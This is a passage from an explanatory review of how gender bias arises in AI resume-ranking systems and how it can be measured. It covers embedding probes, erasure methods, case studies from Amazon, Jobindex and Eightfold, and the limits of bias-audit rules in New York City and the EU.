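The measure may explain this, because it compares men with women but not men with other men. If distillation spreads all biographies further apart, the similarity between men and women falls even if gender plays no part. For example, a model with a similarity of 0.60 both between and within the genders separates men from women less than a model with 0.78 between them and 0.82 within them, yet its score looks worse. Some distillation losses match only the difference between a relevant and an irrelevant text, so the overall level of similarity can drift.

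Yadav suggests that a distilled model copies its teacher's gender associations along with everything else. This could preserve the teacher's bias but wouldn't obviously increase it.

Supporting evidence comes from StereoSet, a benchmark that checks whether a model places stereotyped sentences closer to their context than sentences that contradict the stereotype. The distilled model showed a statistically significant preference for stereotypes about professions (0.0129, against 0.0018 for the base model) and about gender (0.0132). The binary model's gender score was slightly higher (0.0142) but not statistically significant, so this test gives no reason to prefer either method on gender. The profession items concern stereotypes about occupations, which need not involve gender.

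The audit did not vary the training data, and Yadav doesn't describe that data, so we can't tell whether the two fine-tuned models learned from the same texts. The audit also didn't measure rankings, so we can't tell whether a recruiter would see any difference between the models' shortlists. Distillation is worth testing in a resume ranker, but this study doesn't establish that it causes gender gaps.

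### A p-value of nearly zero for a trivial difference

An early version of Yadav's analysis produced a p-value of about zero for a difference in similarity of only 0.0046. It paired every man's biography with every woman's in the same occupation, pooled the pairs, up to 290 million of them, and treated each pair as an independent observation.

The pairs aren't independent, because each biography appears in thousands of them, and an unusual biography affects all of its pairs. For example, 1,000 men and 1,000 women make a million pairs but only 2,000 biographies. Suppose the man's text, the woman's text and the pairing each add variation with a standard deviation of 0.05. The naive standard error of the average, which treats the pairs as independent, is about 0.00009. The correct one is about 0.0022, which is 26 times larger. If two such averages were independent and differed by 0.0046, the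 difference would be about 38 times its naive standard error but only 1.5 times its correct one.

The corrected test uses the occupation as its unit. Each model gets one score per occupation, which gives 28 paired differences between two models. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test ranks these differences by absolute size and checks whether the positive or the negative ones hold a larger share of the total rank than chance would explain. For distillation, all 28 differences have the same sign, so the p-value is 2/2²⁸, or about 7 × 10⁻⁹.

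Yadav also gives each occupation's score a margin of error by resampling the biographies instead of the pairs. This is quick because the average similarity of all pairs equals the dot product of the men's average embedding and the women's. An audit of a ranker could easily contain the same mistake, since one candidate appears in many lists. Even the corrected test leaves out variation between training runs, because it compares only one model per method. A very small p-value also doesn't make the measure reliable, since the measure changes sign when the embeddings are re-centred.

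### Loss functions and negatives in neural search

Research on general search engines offers more direct evidence that the training method matters. In *Mitigating Gender Bias in Neural Retrieval Systems*, Seyedsalehi (2025) first examined a widely used training set of search queries and relevant passages. About 16% of queries about men had relevant passages mainly about women, while more than 22% of queries about women had relevant passages mainly about men. A search model can learn this asymmetry as part of what makes a passage relevant.

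Seyedsalehi changed the loss to penalise strongly gendered passages or reward neutral ones by an adjustable amount. This reduced gender bias in the results and balanced bias reduction with search quality better than earlier methods. Another experiment trained the model on mostly neutral passages first and more gendered ones later, which also reduced bias. The second experiment comes closer to isolating the effect of the training method, although a schedule that shows some passages more often also partly reweights the data.

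Neither technique carries over directly to resumes. In these search experiments, gender is part of a passage's subject matter, but in a resume it belongs to the person being ranked. A penalty on gendered text could therefore lower a woman's rank because she mentions a women's network. Making a ranker blind to gender may not be enough either. In their 2025 study of job ranking, Kumar and colleagues note that methods that align men's and women's embeddings often leave the difference in ranking performance in place.

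The choice of negatives has a more predictable effect. In *ConFit v2*, runner-up mining lowered men's share of the top ten, and the contrastive loss shows how changing the negatives can do this. Suppose a ranker adds w to the score of every woman's resume. If the loss compares a woman's accepted resume only with other women's resumes, every term gains the same factor, exp(w/T), which cancels, so the loss is the same for any w.

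In the earlier example with one accepted resume and two negatives, the loss was 0.31. A penalty of 0.10 on all three resumes does not change the loss. If only the accepted candidate is a woman, the same penalty raises the loss to 1.31, and training will tend to reduce the penalty. If only the negatives are women, the penalty lowers the loss, and training will reinforce the penalty.

When the negatives have the same gender as the accepted candidate, a ranker therefore can't learn a general penalty on women from biased acceptances, and fair acceptances can't correct a penalty that came with the encoder. In the illustrative model, v is then zero and w stays at w₀. The protection is incomplete in *ConFit v2* because its loss also ranks job posts for each resume. An association between gender and certain kinds of work changes from post to post, so it doesn't cancel in that part of the loss.

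## Measuring gender information inside the encoder

Examining the embeddings directly takes less compute than swapping encoders or rebalancing hiring records, which require a new training run for every comparison. Association tests measure whether certain words lie closer to male words than to female ones. Probes are small classifiers that try to predict a candidate's gender from the embedding. Erasure removes the part of each embedding that varies with gender, so a developer can rank the candidates again and see whose rank changes.

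A successful probe proves only that the encoder contains gender information. A ranker can contain that information without using it, as the FairCVdb models trained on unbiased scores did. Erasure comes closer to testing whether the ranker uses gender information, but it can also remove information about skills or experience that correlates with gender.

### Association tests

The best-known association test is WEAT, the Word Embedding Association Test. It needs two sets of target words, such as engineering jobs and care jobs, and two sets of attribute words, such as male and female words. Kitahara and Yamaguchi's test was a version of it, with whole job posts as targets. As in their test, a target's association s is its average similarity to the male words minus its average similarity to the female words, and the effect size is

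d = (average s of the first target set − average s of the second) / standard deviation of s over all target words

A tiny example has two words in each target set and one in each attribute set:

| Target word | Similarity to "he" | Similarity to "she" | s |
|---|---|---|---|
| engineer | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| developer | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.02 |
| nurse | 0.27 | 0.30 | −0.03 |
| secretary | 0.25 | 0.30 | −0.05 |

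The two sets average 0.04 and −0.04, and the standard deviation is 0.043, so d = 0.08/0.043 = 1.86, which is large by the conventional threshold of 0.8. However, d would still be 1.86 if all four associations were ten times smaller. A high effect size means that the words divide cleanly by gender, but match scores may still differ little.

### Do association scores predict a gap?

Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, tested whether the WEAT scores of word embeddings predict bias in models that use them. They trained embeddings with two older methods, word2vec and fastText, and made them more or less biased by either dropping selected sentences from the training text or changing the vectors directly. They used the embeddings in models for detecting hate speech and for working out whom a pronoun refers to.

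Across hundreds of trained models, no correlation between WEAT and the models' performance gaps held for every task and language. On the pronoun task, there was a moderate positive correlation with word2vec but not with fastText. For English hate speech, the correlation with the recall gap was positive when the vectors had been moved and negative when sentences had been dropped.

Katô and Miyao (2024), in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, suspected that the two measures captured different biases. For example, one WEAT list compares mathematics with the arts, while the pronoun test, WinoBias, covers occupations such as physician and secretary. They repeated the experiment with 45 versions of the embeddings and also ran WEAT with words from each task's data.

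| Task | Words used in WEAT | Correlation between WEAT and the gender gap |
|---|---|---|
| WinoBias | Standard lists | −0.22 to 0.11 |
| WinoBias | From WinoBias | 0.83 to 0.91 |
| Hate speech | Standard lists | −0.25 to 0.24 |
| Hate speech | From the hate speech data | −0.14 to 0.33 |

Matching the words made a large difference on one task and little on the other. However, Katô and Miyao also changed which words' vectors they altered. For the high correlations, they altered the vectors of the WinoBias words and measured both WEAT and the performance gap on those words. This shows that the two measures change together in response to a direct edit. It is weaker evidence that WEAT could distinguish the fairer of two unedited encoders. Even at a WEAT of zero, a gap of about 0.1 in F1 remained, on a scale from 0 to 1.

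The text used for the measurement matters too. Orgad and Belinkov (2022), in *Choose Your Lenses*, compared RoBERTa models fine-tuned to predict occupations from biographies, using a probe to measure how easily gender could be extracted from each one. The probe's results explained 57% of the variation in one measure of the gender gap when it was run on biographies, but 2.5% when it was run on WinoBias sentences. An auditor of a resume ranker should therefore measure its encoder on resumes and job posts, not on general word lists.

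Evidence from newer models is also mixed. *RPAM* (Hodel, West and Caliskan, 2026) measures associations by how likely a language model is to continue one word with another. Across 399 words, this measure correlated at 0.73 with pleasantness ratings from a Mistral chat model. But most of those words had nothing to do with social groups, and rating a word's pleasantness is much closer to what the measure captures than ranking resumes is.

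Abdullah X (2026), in *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage*, tested decisions directly, using Chilean surnames and social class instead of gender. When forced to guess, seven of eight chat models gave surnames associated with the elite significantly higher status than common ones. But swapping the surnames on otherwise identical profiles, some of them for jobs, barely changed most models' scores. The strength of the association and the effect on decisions had a correlation of 0.20 across the eight models, though with so few models the study could easily have missed a moderate relation. Results from chat models may also not carry over to embedding rankers.

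### What a probe can detect

To build a probe, a developer collects embeddings of resumes whose authors' gender is known, trains a classifier such as logistic regression on some of them, and tests it on the rest. The usual score is AUC, which here is the probability that the probe correctly identifies the man's resume in a random pair of one man's and one woman's. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

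Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, tested how well gender could be predicted from OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large embeddings of 1,112 applications to a master's program in public policy. Each application included a resume, essays, transcripts and letters of recommendation. The AUC was 0.996, and it was still 0.812 after they replaced names, pronouns and other gendered terms with neutral ones. Gender could be predicted about as well from scrubbed biographies in FairCVdb.

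A low AUC is harder to interpret. Hai and Li (2026), in *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, show that it depends heavily on how many texts contain a gender cue at all. Suppose a share α of resumes contain one, and the encoder separates those perfectly. The probe can then order any pair in which at least one resume has a cue. It has to guess for the remaining (1 − α)² of pairs, and gets half of them right. The best possible AUC is therefore

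AUC = 1 − (1 − α)²/2

If 30% of resumes contain a gender cue, the highest possible AUC is 0.755, even if the encoder captures every cue. Small samples also make the signal harder to detect. If the cues put men's and women's embeddings one standard deviation apart, Hai and Li's formula implies that a test on 100 texts needs cues in about half of them to have an 80% chance of detecting the signal. With 10,000 texts, cues in 5% are enough. An AUC near 0.5 from a small audit may only mean that it had too few texts to detect the signal.

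### Stripping gender cues from real resumes

Parasurama and Sedoc (2021), in *Degendering Resumes for Fair Algorithmic Resume Screening*, tested how much text they had to delete from resumes to hide gender. They started with 709,000 resumes from applicants to eight US technology firms. To keep their classifiers from just learning which occupations men and women apply for, they paired each man with a woman who had the same degree and field, similar skills, and experience within two years of his. This left 348,000 resumes. Their classifiers were a simple word-count model and BigBird, a language model for long documents.

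| Text removed | Classifier | AUC, all resumes | AUC, applicants for the same job |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Word counts | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| Names and contact details | Word counts | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| Also gendered words and hobbies | Word counts | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Also gendered words and hobbies | BigBird | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| Also the 1,000 most predictive terms | BigBird | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Also the 10,000 most predictive terms | BigBird | 0.72 | 0.71 |
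| Also the 20,000 most predictive terms | BigBird | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| Also the 40,000 most predictive terms | BigBird | 0.54 | 0.52 |

The stronger model recovered much of the gender information that the weaker model could no longer detect after the first deletions. It relied on some obvious terms, such as "sorority" names and "ballet", but also on ordinary work vocabulary, including "forklift", "mechanical" and "organized".

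To measure how removing gender information affected screening, Parasurama and Sedoc trained another BigBird model to predict which applicants got a callback, and tested it on the same stripped resumes. Its performance held up until the gender AUC had fallen to about 0.7, then declined, and the model was useless by the time gender was almost undetectable.

The estimates of remaining gender information and lost accuracy are both uncertain, because the researchers deleted the terms only from the test resumes and did not retrain the gender classifier after each deletion. A new classifier trained on stripped text might find other cues, so the later rows probably understate how much gender information was left. A screening model trained on stripped text might also adapt and lose less accuracy. And since the model predicted recruiters' callbacks, some of the accuracy it lost may have come from reproducing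 bias in those callbacks.

### Information that is present but not used

A probe result can be combined with the label bias to predict how much a model will favour one gender. Isley and colleagues treated the real admission scores as fair, then raised men's scores by an average of b points and lowered women's by the same amount. They trained a linear model on the altered scores and compared its predictions for counterfactual twins. Their formula for the average gap is

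twin gap = gap with fair labels + 2b × (change in the predicted probability that the applicant is a man)

Swapping the cues changed that probability by 0.912. With fair labels, the feminine version scored 0.67 points higher on a scale from 4 to 20. The researchers' explanation is that the embeddings miss some facts that matter for admission and correlate with gender, and the model uses gender as a stand-in for them.

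With b = 1, the formula gives men an advantage of 1.15 points. With b = 0.37, the two terms cancel. A twin test would then show no average gap, even though the labels favour men by 0.74 points and a probe identifies gender almost perfectly. So neither a high probe AUC nor a twin gap of zero is enough to show whether a model has learned from biased labels.

In *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters*, Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov (2022) show what can happen to information that a model isn't using. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on several versions of the training data to predict occupations from biographies, then froze the encoder and retrained only the output layer on the original, unbalanced data. Their probe measure, compression, is higher when a probe needs fewer examples to learn to predict gender. The last two columns show how strongly the gap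 between men and women in each occupation followed the share of women in it.

| RoBERTa encoder | Compression | Correlation, before retraining the output layer | Correlation, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 5.61 | | |
| Pretrained | 10.12 | | |
| Fine-tuned, original data | 4.12 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Fine-tuned, men and women balanced by deletion | 3.57 | 0.32 | 0.70 |
| Fine-tuned, men and women balanced by repetition | 8.52 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
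| Fine-tuned, gendered words removed | 1.70 | 0.70 | 0.71 |

Balancing by deletion appeared to work, but the encoder had kept the information, and training a new output layer restored most of the pattern. The same could happen to a firm that freezes a "debiased" encoder and trains a new scorer on its own hiring records. Retraining also affects the 57% that Orgad and Belinkov cite. In the original study, the probe explained 20% before the output layer was retrained and 57% after.

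### Erasing a gender direction

The simplest form of erasure subtracts one direction from every embedding. Let g be the difference between the men's and the women's average embeddings, scaled to length one. The erased version of an embedding x is

x′ = x − (x·g)g

A two-dimensional example shows how this can succeed or mislead. Each resume vector has one number for experience and one for wording, where positive means more masculine. The score is the dot product of the resume and job post vectors, which are not scaled to length one, for simplicity.

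In the first pool, men and women have the same average experience and differ only in wording, so g = (0, 1). The job post is (1, 0.2), which gives some credit for masculine wording. In the second pool, men also have more experience on average, so g = (0.6, 0.8). Its job post is (1, 0), which rewards experience alone. The same three candidates appear in both pools.

| Candidate | Experience, wording | Post that rewards wording: before → after | Post that rewards experience alone: before → after |
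|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.70, −0.30 | 0.64 → 0.70 | 0.70 → 0.59 |
| Ben | 0.65, 0.30 | 0.71 → 0.65 | 0.65 → 0.27 |
| Carl | 0.50, −0.10 | 0.48 → 0.50 | 0.50 → 0.37 |

In the first pool, erasure moves Ana above Ben, which correctly shows that wording had put him ahead. In the second pool, Ben's overlap with g is 0.6 × 0.65 + 0.8 × 0.30 = 0.63. Subtracting 0.63 × (0.6, 0.8) leaves (0.27, −0.20), so his score drops to 0.27 and Carl, who has less experience, now ranks above him. The original scores ignored wording, so this change happened because erasure removed experience along with gender.

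A developer can avoid much of this problem by estimating g from counterfactual twins, whose experience is identical. In the second pool, g would then be (0, 1), and erasing it would leave the experience-only ranking unchanged. However, this method covers only the cues that differ between the twins.

*Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) proposes SPLICE, a projection that removes gender from embeddings while keeping their covariance with a chosen label. For a ranker, that label would usually be recruiters' decisions, which may themselves be biased. The paper also proves that if a developer retrains an unregularised linear scorer after erasure, every method that removes the same directions gives the same predictions. A cosine ranker has no scorer to retrain, so its results can depend on the erasure method.

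### What linear erasure leaves behind

*LEACE* (2023) proves that a linear classifier can learn nothing about gender from embeddings if and only if men and women have the same average embedding. For a fixed job post, the match score is a weighted sum of the numbers in the resume's embedding, as long as nobody rescales the embeddings after erasure. So if men and women have the same average embedding, they also have the same average score on every post.

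That result is fair if the men and women are equally qualified, but if the women are better qualified, erasure takes away their lead. Isley and colleagues make the same objection to methods that try to make embeddings independent of gender, because selection would then have to match each group's share of the applicants.

The gender direction also has to be estimated from resumes. Parasurama and Sedoc tried word2vec embeddings from which earlier researchers had removed a gender direction based on word pairs such as "he" and "she". The AUC for predicting gender from resumes fell only from 0.68 to 0.67. Because that direction wasn't estimated from resumes, the result doesn't rule out projection for resumes.

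A nonlinear scorer can still recover gender after linear erasure. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) reports that after LEACE, a classifier still identified the gender associated with GloVe word vectors 96% of the time. Stronger methods reduced this to about 53% but also damaged the vectors' meaning. The correlation with human judgements of word similarity fell from 0.70 to 0.56–0.58, whereas LEACE left it at 0.69. Linear erasure may therefore be adequate for testing a cosine ranker, but not for a neural network or a re-ranker that takes the embeddings as input.

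Isley and colleagues took the opposite approach and kept only information that matters for the decision. With admissions staff, they defined 396 measures, such as grades in particular courses and years of work in each sector, and had GPT-5 models score every application on them. Even with heavily biased labels, models trained on these measures showed virtually no gap between twins and selected applicants with higher true scores than those chosen by models trained on text embeddings. Biased labels can still distort the weights, for example by giving too little credit for public service if women do more of it.

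### Before and after fine-tuning

To tell whether the result of a probe or erasure test on a finished ranker comes from pretraining or fine-tuning, a developer has to run the same test on the encoder before fine-tuning.

The compression figures for RoBERTa show why a single measurement isn't enough. Even with random weights, the encoder gave a compression of 5.61, because words such as "she" in the input still affect its output. Pretraining nearly doubled the figure, and fine-tuning on occupations then cut it by more than half. On the pronoun task, Orgad and colleagues found that fine-tuning instead raised compression, from 0.96 to 1.98. Training on biased scores had also made gender easier to predict inside the FairCVdb rankers.

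These changes concern only the presence of gender information. To trace its use, the developer has to erase the gender direction from both the original and the fine-tuned encoder, estimating it separately each time because fine-tuning moves the embeddings. If erasing it changes the original encoder's ranking, pretraining or general retrieval training may have created the dependence on gender. If erasing it changes only the fine-tuned ranking, the hiring data or the training method probably created the dependence, even if the original encoder already contained the gender information. The comparison is more reliable when the direction is estimated from twins, because a direction estimated another way may overlap with experience. Fine-tuning also teaches a ranker to give more weight to experience, so erasing an overlapping direction would have a larger effect after fine-tuning even if the ranker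 had learned nothing about gender.

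## Evidence from recruitment platforms in use

Probing or retraining a ranker requires access to its encoder and training records, which firms seldom give to outsiders. Evidence about rankers in use therefore consists mostly of outcomes: who appeared on a list, whom a recruiter contacted, who got an interview. These records show how large a gender gap is and where it occurs, but they seldom reveal what caused it.

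### Amazon's abandoned tool

The best-known case is an experiment at Amazon. Dastin (2018) described it for Reuters in *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, based on interviews with five people familiar with it. From 2014, a team built programs to rate candidates from one to five stars. The team trained 500 models, each for a particular job function and location, to recognise about 50,000 terms from past candidates' resumes, which Amazon had received over ten years, mostly from men.

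By 2015, Amazon had realised that its models' ratings of candidates for software and other technical jobs were not gender-neutral. The models marked down resumes that contained the word "women's", as in the name of a women's chess club, and graduates of two women's colleges. They favoured verbs more common on male engineers' resumes, such as "executed" and "captured". Amazon edited the programs to treat the known terms as neutral, but this did not guarantee that the models would not discriminate in other ways.

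Amazon disbanded the team by early 2017. Besides its gender bias, the tool often recommended unqualified people, and its results were almost random. Amazon declined to comment on the technical difficulties. It said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, but did not dispute that they had looked at its recommendations.

The penalty on resumes containing the word "women's" is usually attributed to most of the resumes having come from men. Whether that explanation is sufficient depends on what the models learned to predict, which Dastin does not specify. If they predicted which applicants Amazon had accepted, a penalty would also require a lower acceptance rate for women, or so few resumes with the word "women's" that the models misjudged it by chance. But the team also wanted to search the web for people worth recruiting, so the models may have learned to recognise people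 who resembled past applicants. In that case, a male majority would be enough to produce the penalty even if every past decision had been fair.

Dastin's account fits label bias and sample imbalance about equally well. It provides little evidence about encoder bias, because it describes models that learned from terms on resumes and mentions no pretrained encoder. It also wasn't a controlled test. Dastin gives no figure for the size of the penalty and describes no comparison with models trained on balanced records.

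### Recruiters and an algorithm at Jobindex

Much better figures come from Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal. In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, Kaya and Bogers (2026) analysed 58,765 jobs that Jobindex's recruiters completed between April 2023 and July 2025. Kaya works for Jobindex and, unlike Bogers, had access to the data.

For each job at Jobindex, a cross-encoder recommends 100 candidates from a database of more than 180,000 resumes. The recruiter can check this list or go straight to a keyword search, which uses no learned ranking. Recruiters then contact about 23 people per job on average. Jobindex has hidden candidates' names, photographs and gender from recruiters since 2021.

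Kaya and Bogers report impact ratios for women relative to men. They inferred gender from first names when candidates hadn't stated it. The baseline is every resume online that month, regardless of occupation.

| Candidates | Impact ratio |
|---|---|
| The algorithm's 100 recommendations | 0.642 |
| The algorithm's top K | 0.699 |
| Viewed by recruiters who skipped the list | 0.687 |
| Clicked by recruiters who skipped the list | 0.693 |
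| Contacted by recruiters who skipped the list | 0.813 |
| Contacted by recruiters who checked the list | 0.854 |

K is the number of people the recruiter contacted for the job, so the top K are the candidates Jobindex would have contacted if it had automatically used the algorithm's first choices. Women make up about 48% of the resumes with a known gender. At that share, a ratio of 0.642 means that about 37% of the recommended candidates were women, and a ratio of 0.813 means that about 43% of the contacted candidates were women. Women were therefore underrepresented in both groups, but more so among the recommended candidates.

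### What could produce the Jobindex pattern

Part of the shortfall may come from the mix of jobs, as with the top-ten shares in *ConFit v2*. Suppose half of the resumes are in a field that is 80% men, and the other half are in a field that is 80% women. If 65% of the recommended places are for jobs in the male-dominated field, a ranker that always picks the right field and does not use gender has an impact ratio of 0.69, almost exactly the algorithm's figure for the top K.

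On the jobs where recruiters skipped the list, the published averages imply a top-K ratio of roughly 0.68 for the algorithm, compared with 0.813 for the people the recruiters contacted. Both figures cover the same jobs, so the mix of jobs can't explain why recruiters reached more women. Either the algorithm ranked women too low, or the recruiters favored women, perhaps unintentionally. The study has no measure of who was qualified, which would be needed to decide between these explanations.

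If the algorithm did rank women too low, the source is unclear. Jobindex trained it on whether contacted candidates replied positively or negatively to a job. Kaya and Bogers suggest that it may have learned historical bias from the years when recruiters could see names and photographs. The labels are candidates' replies, so this bias would have entered mainly through recruiters' choice of whom to contact, a case of selective labels. Women may also have replied less positively to some kinds of job, which would create label imbalance without any bias by recruiters. Encoder bias is possible too if the cross-encoder started from a pretrained model, as most do. The study includes no counterfactual twins and no ranking from the model before training on the replies.

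At Jobindex, the shortfall of women was smaller near the top of the list than in the full list. If the algorithm took the same amount off every woman's score, the shortfall would normally be larger near the top, so this is evidence against a uniform penalty. The evidence is weak because the two figures weight the jobs differently. Every job contributes 100 people to the full list, while jobs with more contacts contribute more people to the top K.

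The top-K ratio also rose by about 0.002 a month, or roughly 0.05 over the whole period, although Jobindex never retrained the model. Kaya and Bogers attribute the rise to a change in the gender make-up of the database, but a change in the mix of jobs could have the same effect. Either way, an auditor who compared the first and last months might have credited the developers with an improvement they hadn't made.

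The ratio was 0.650 among the people recruiters viewed on the recommended list and 0.791 among those they contacted from it, so a woman who had been viewed was about 22% more likely than a man to be contacted. Most of this advantage must have a cause other than the algorithm applying a higher standard to women, which would have made the women on the list better matches. The same calculation gives women an advantage of about 18% among recruiters who skipped the list and used keyword search, which had no learned model that could have penalised women.

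Kaya and Bogers conclude that recruiters and the algorithm together produce the fairest results, because the ratio for contacted candidates was 0.854 when recruiters checked the list and 0.813 when they skipped it. But recruiters chose which lists to check, partly based on the industry and how difficult the job seemed. The algorithm's own 100 recommendations had a ratio of 0.659 for jobs whose lists were checked, and the averages imply about 0.61 for the rest. The same model produced both sets, so the jobs must have differed. The gap between these two ratios is about as large as the improvement credited to combining recruiters and the algorithm.

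The study also breaks down contacts by the category of the candidate's resume. This time the baseline includes only resumes in the same category.

| Resume category | Majority | Impact ratio for contacts |
|---|---|---|
| Telecommunications and data communication | 76% men | 0.37 |
| Electrician | 81% men | 0.59 |
| Executive management and board of directors | 75% men | 1.39 |
| Childcare | 64% women | 0.73 |
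| Nurse and midwife | 71% women | 0.87 |
| Medical secretary | 88% women | 2.43 |

Women had the higher contact rate in only 13 of the 87 categories. Men had the higher rate in nine of the ten most male-dominated categories, while men and women each had the higher rate in five of the ten most female-dominated ones. So women's overall shortfall doesn't come only from a surplus of jobs in male-dominated fields.

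These categories are still broad, and a classifier assigns them automatically. A woman whose resume is classified under "electrician" may do the accounts for an electrical firm, in which case recruiters would have good reason not to contact her about wiring jobs. The breakdown also covers only people recruiters contacted, so we can't tell in which occupations the algorithm's recommendations fell furthest short.

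### A vendor compares its ranker with language models

*Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues, 2025) compared Match Score, a ranker trained on hiring data, with nine general language models. All four researchers worked for Eightfold.ai, which owns Match Score. The company had a commercial interest in the result, since employers have less reason to buy a specialised ranker if they can get good scores from a general model.

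The test used about 10,000 real candidate-job pairs from 2023 and 2024. A pair counted as successful if the candidate reached a stage such as an on-site interview, an offer or a hire. Eightfold removed names and other personal details from the resumes and gave every model the same text. The language models received instructions but no training on hiring records, and newer models have since replaced them.

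Match Score was the most accurate. Its AUC for telling successful candidates from unsuccessful ones was 0.85. The best language models, GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5, reached 0.77. To measure fairness, Anzenberg and colleagues counted a candidate as selected if the score was at or above the model's median. They report selection rates by gender for three models:

| Model | AUC | Women selected | Men selected | Impact ratio |
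|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match Score | 0.85 | 64.2% | 59.9% | 1.07 |
| GPT-4o | 0.76 | 68.4% | 68.2% | 1.00 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.76 | 51.8% | 55.8% | 0.93 |

Match Score selected women more often than men. Anzenberg and colleagues describe its outcomes as the most equitable, which is true for race but not for gender. Dividing the lower selection rate by the higher one gives gender ratios of 0.997 for GPT-4o and 0.938 for o3-mini, both closer to parity than Match Score's 0.933. The other seven language models ranged from 0.850 to 0.928. No model fell below 0.80 on gender, whereas eight of the nine language models did on race.

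A median cut-off is a lenient test of a ranker. In the earlier example of a large pool where women's scores are slightly lower on average, the impact ratio is 0.78 at the median, but 0.58 for the top tenth and 0.44 for the top hundredth. A model could look nearly fair in Eightfold's test and still produce a large gap in a shortlist of ten.

The accuracy figures may also favour Match Score, because the comparison does not rule out that recruiters saw its ratings while deciding whom to interview. If they did, the labels partly reflect those ratings, and a model that produces similar ratings will appear more accurate.

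Anzenberg and colleagues suggest that the language models' disparities come from imbalances in their training data or from subtle wording that correlates with demographic groups. But Match Score differs from those models in its design, training data and safeguards against bias, so the comparison can't show which of these explains its results. The men and women in the data also applied for different jobs, and the results don't include success rates by gender. If the women succeeded more often, a ranker that predicted outcomes accurately would also select them more often. The study shows that a ranker trained on hiring records need not disadvantage women overall, but it doesn't show that those records were fair or that pretraining caused the language models' gaps.

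### What pooled results can hide

Eightfold's ratios combine many employers and jobs. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) shows why that matters, though it examines race and a different kind of hiring tool. The study covers about 4.2 million applications for 1,746 positions. The vendor, pymetrics, scored applicants on how they played online games, not on their resumes.

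Across all positions, the models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of White applicants, a ratio of 0.90. However, 10.6% of the positions with enough data had a statistically significant ratio below 0.80 for Black applicants. These positions received about a quarter of all applications from Black candidates.

Pooling results across posts can hide gender gaps. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for each of two posts, one in engineering and one in nursing. A tool recommends 60 men and 40 women for the engineering post, and 40 men and 60 women for the nursing post. Dividing the lower recommendation rate by the higher gives 0.67 for each post, but 1 when the posts are pooled.

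Breaking results down by position shows where a disparity occurs but not why. In Stanford University's *AI hiring tools show racial bias* (2026), Dan Jurafsky, one of the researchers, said "we don't know what is causing" the disparities.

### Would the required audits find a cause?

New York City's Local Law 144 bars employers from using an automated hiring tool unless it has had a bias audit within the past year. The law also requires a public summary of the audit and notices to candidates, according to DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*. It remains in force, but DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the State Comptroller judged its enforcement "ineffective" in December 2025. Enforcement may be getting stronger. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a client alert from November, notes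 that DCWP has gained funding, staff and a research and analytics division, and advises companies to list the automated hiring tools they use.

Even with better enforcement, the audits wouldn't identify what causes a gap. The Rules of the City of New York's *§ 5-301 Bias Audit* requires only selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race and by combinations of the two, plus a count of people whose category is unknown. For tools that produce scores, selection means scoring above the median, so the audit can miss a gap at the top of the list. In the official example for a resume screener, which pools applicants from several employers, 48% of 1,390 men and 47% of 1,181 women pass, a ratio of 0.979. Bommasani and colleagues point out that such pooling obscures differences between positions and even between employers. The rule doesn't require the auditor to compare equally qualified people,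 examine the training data or test the encoder.

The European Union's AI Act comes closer because it regulates the data as well as the results. It classes recruitment systems as high-risk by default. Article 10 requires providers of high-risk systems to examine their training, validation and testing data for biases likely to lead to discrimination, and to take measures against them. In May 2026, Bommasani and colleagues gave August 2, 2026 as the start date for the duties on these systems. The European Commission had proposed in November 2025 to postpone them by up to 16 months, so the Act's current text may give a later date.

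Examining hiring records under Article 10 should reveal sample imbalance and label imbalance, since both can be counted. Label bias is harder to establish without an independent measure of qualifications. A firm that builds its ranker on another company's encoder may be unable to inspect the pretraining text. It could still run twin tests on the encoder, but Article 10 doesn't specifically require them.

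## How to find the main source in a given ranker

A firm that has its ranker's encoder and training records can separate the causes much better than the audits these laws require. Steps 1 to 3 of the procedure below need only the existing ranker and records. Step 4 retrains the ranker with one or more causes removed, and step 5 checks whether the differences could be due to chance. Retraining is expensive, and it is unnecessary if the earlier steps show that the gap comes from the candidate pool.

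The procedure explains the gap in actual rankings, not the causal effect of being a woman. *Nonparametric Causal Decomposition of Group Disparities* (2023) likewise decomposes observed disparities, because the causal effect of belonging to a group may be ill-defined. The procedure measures the gap as the shortfall, which is women's share of the pool minus their share of the top ten, averaged over job posts.

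### Step 1: compare each shortlist with its own pool

For each post, the developer counts the women among the candidates the ranker scored and among the top ten. One list is too short to support a conclusion, so the developer adds up the counts from many lists. Across 50 posts, each with a different pool of 12 women and 28 men, random rankings would place 150 women in the top tens on average, with a standard deviation of 9. A total of 120 would be very unlikely by chance, even though it is only 0.6 fewer women per list.

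Ferrara warns that fixed thresholds such as 0.80 raise false alarms in small groups and miss real disparities in large ones, and proposes a test that adapts to group size and reports the smallest disparity it could detect. Without that figure, finding no gap in an occupation with three posts is very weak evidence that there is none.

The developer should also keep the sign of each difference. Iommi and colleagues use two measures. One compares shares at several cut-offs and takes absolute values, so a shortage and a surplus of women both raise it. The other is based on the difference between the groups' selection rates and keeps the sign. Only signed results for each occupation would reveal an encoder bias that ranks women lower in some occupations and higher in others.

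### Step 2: rank twins before and after fine-tuning

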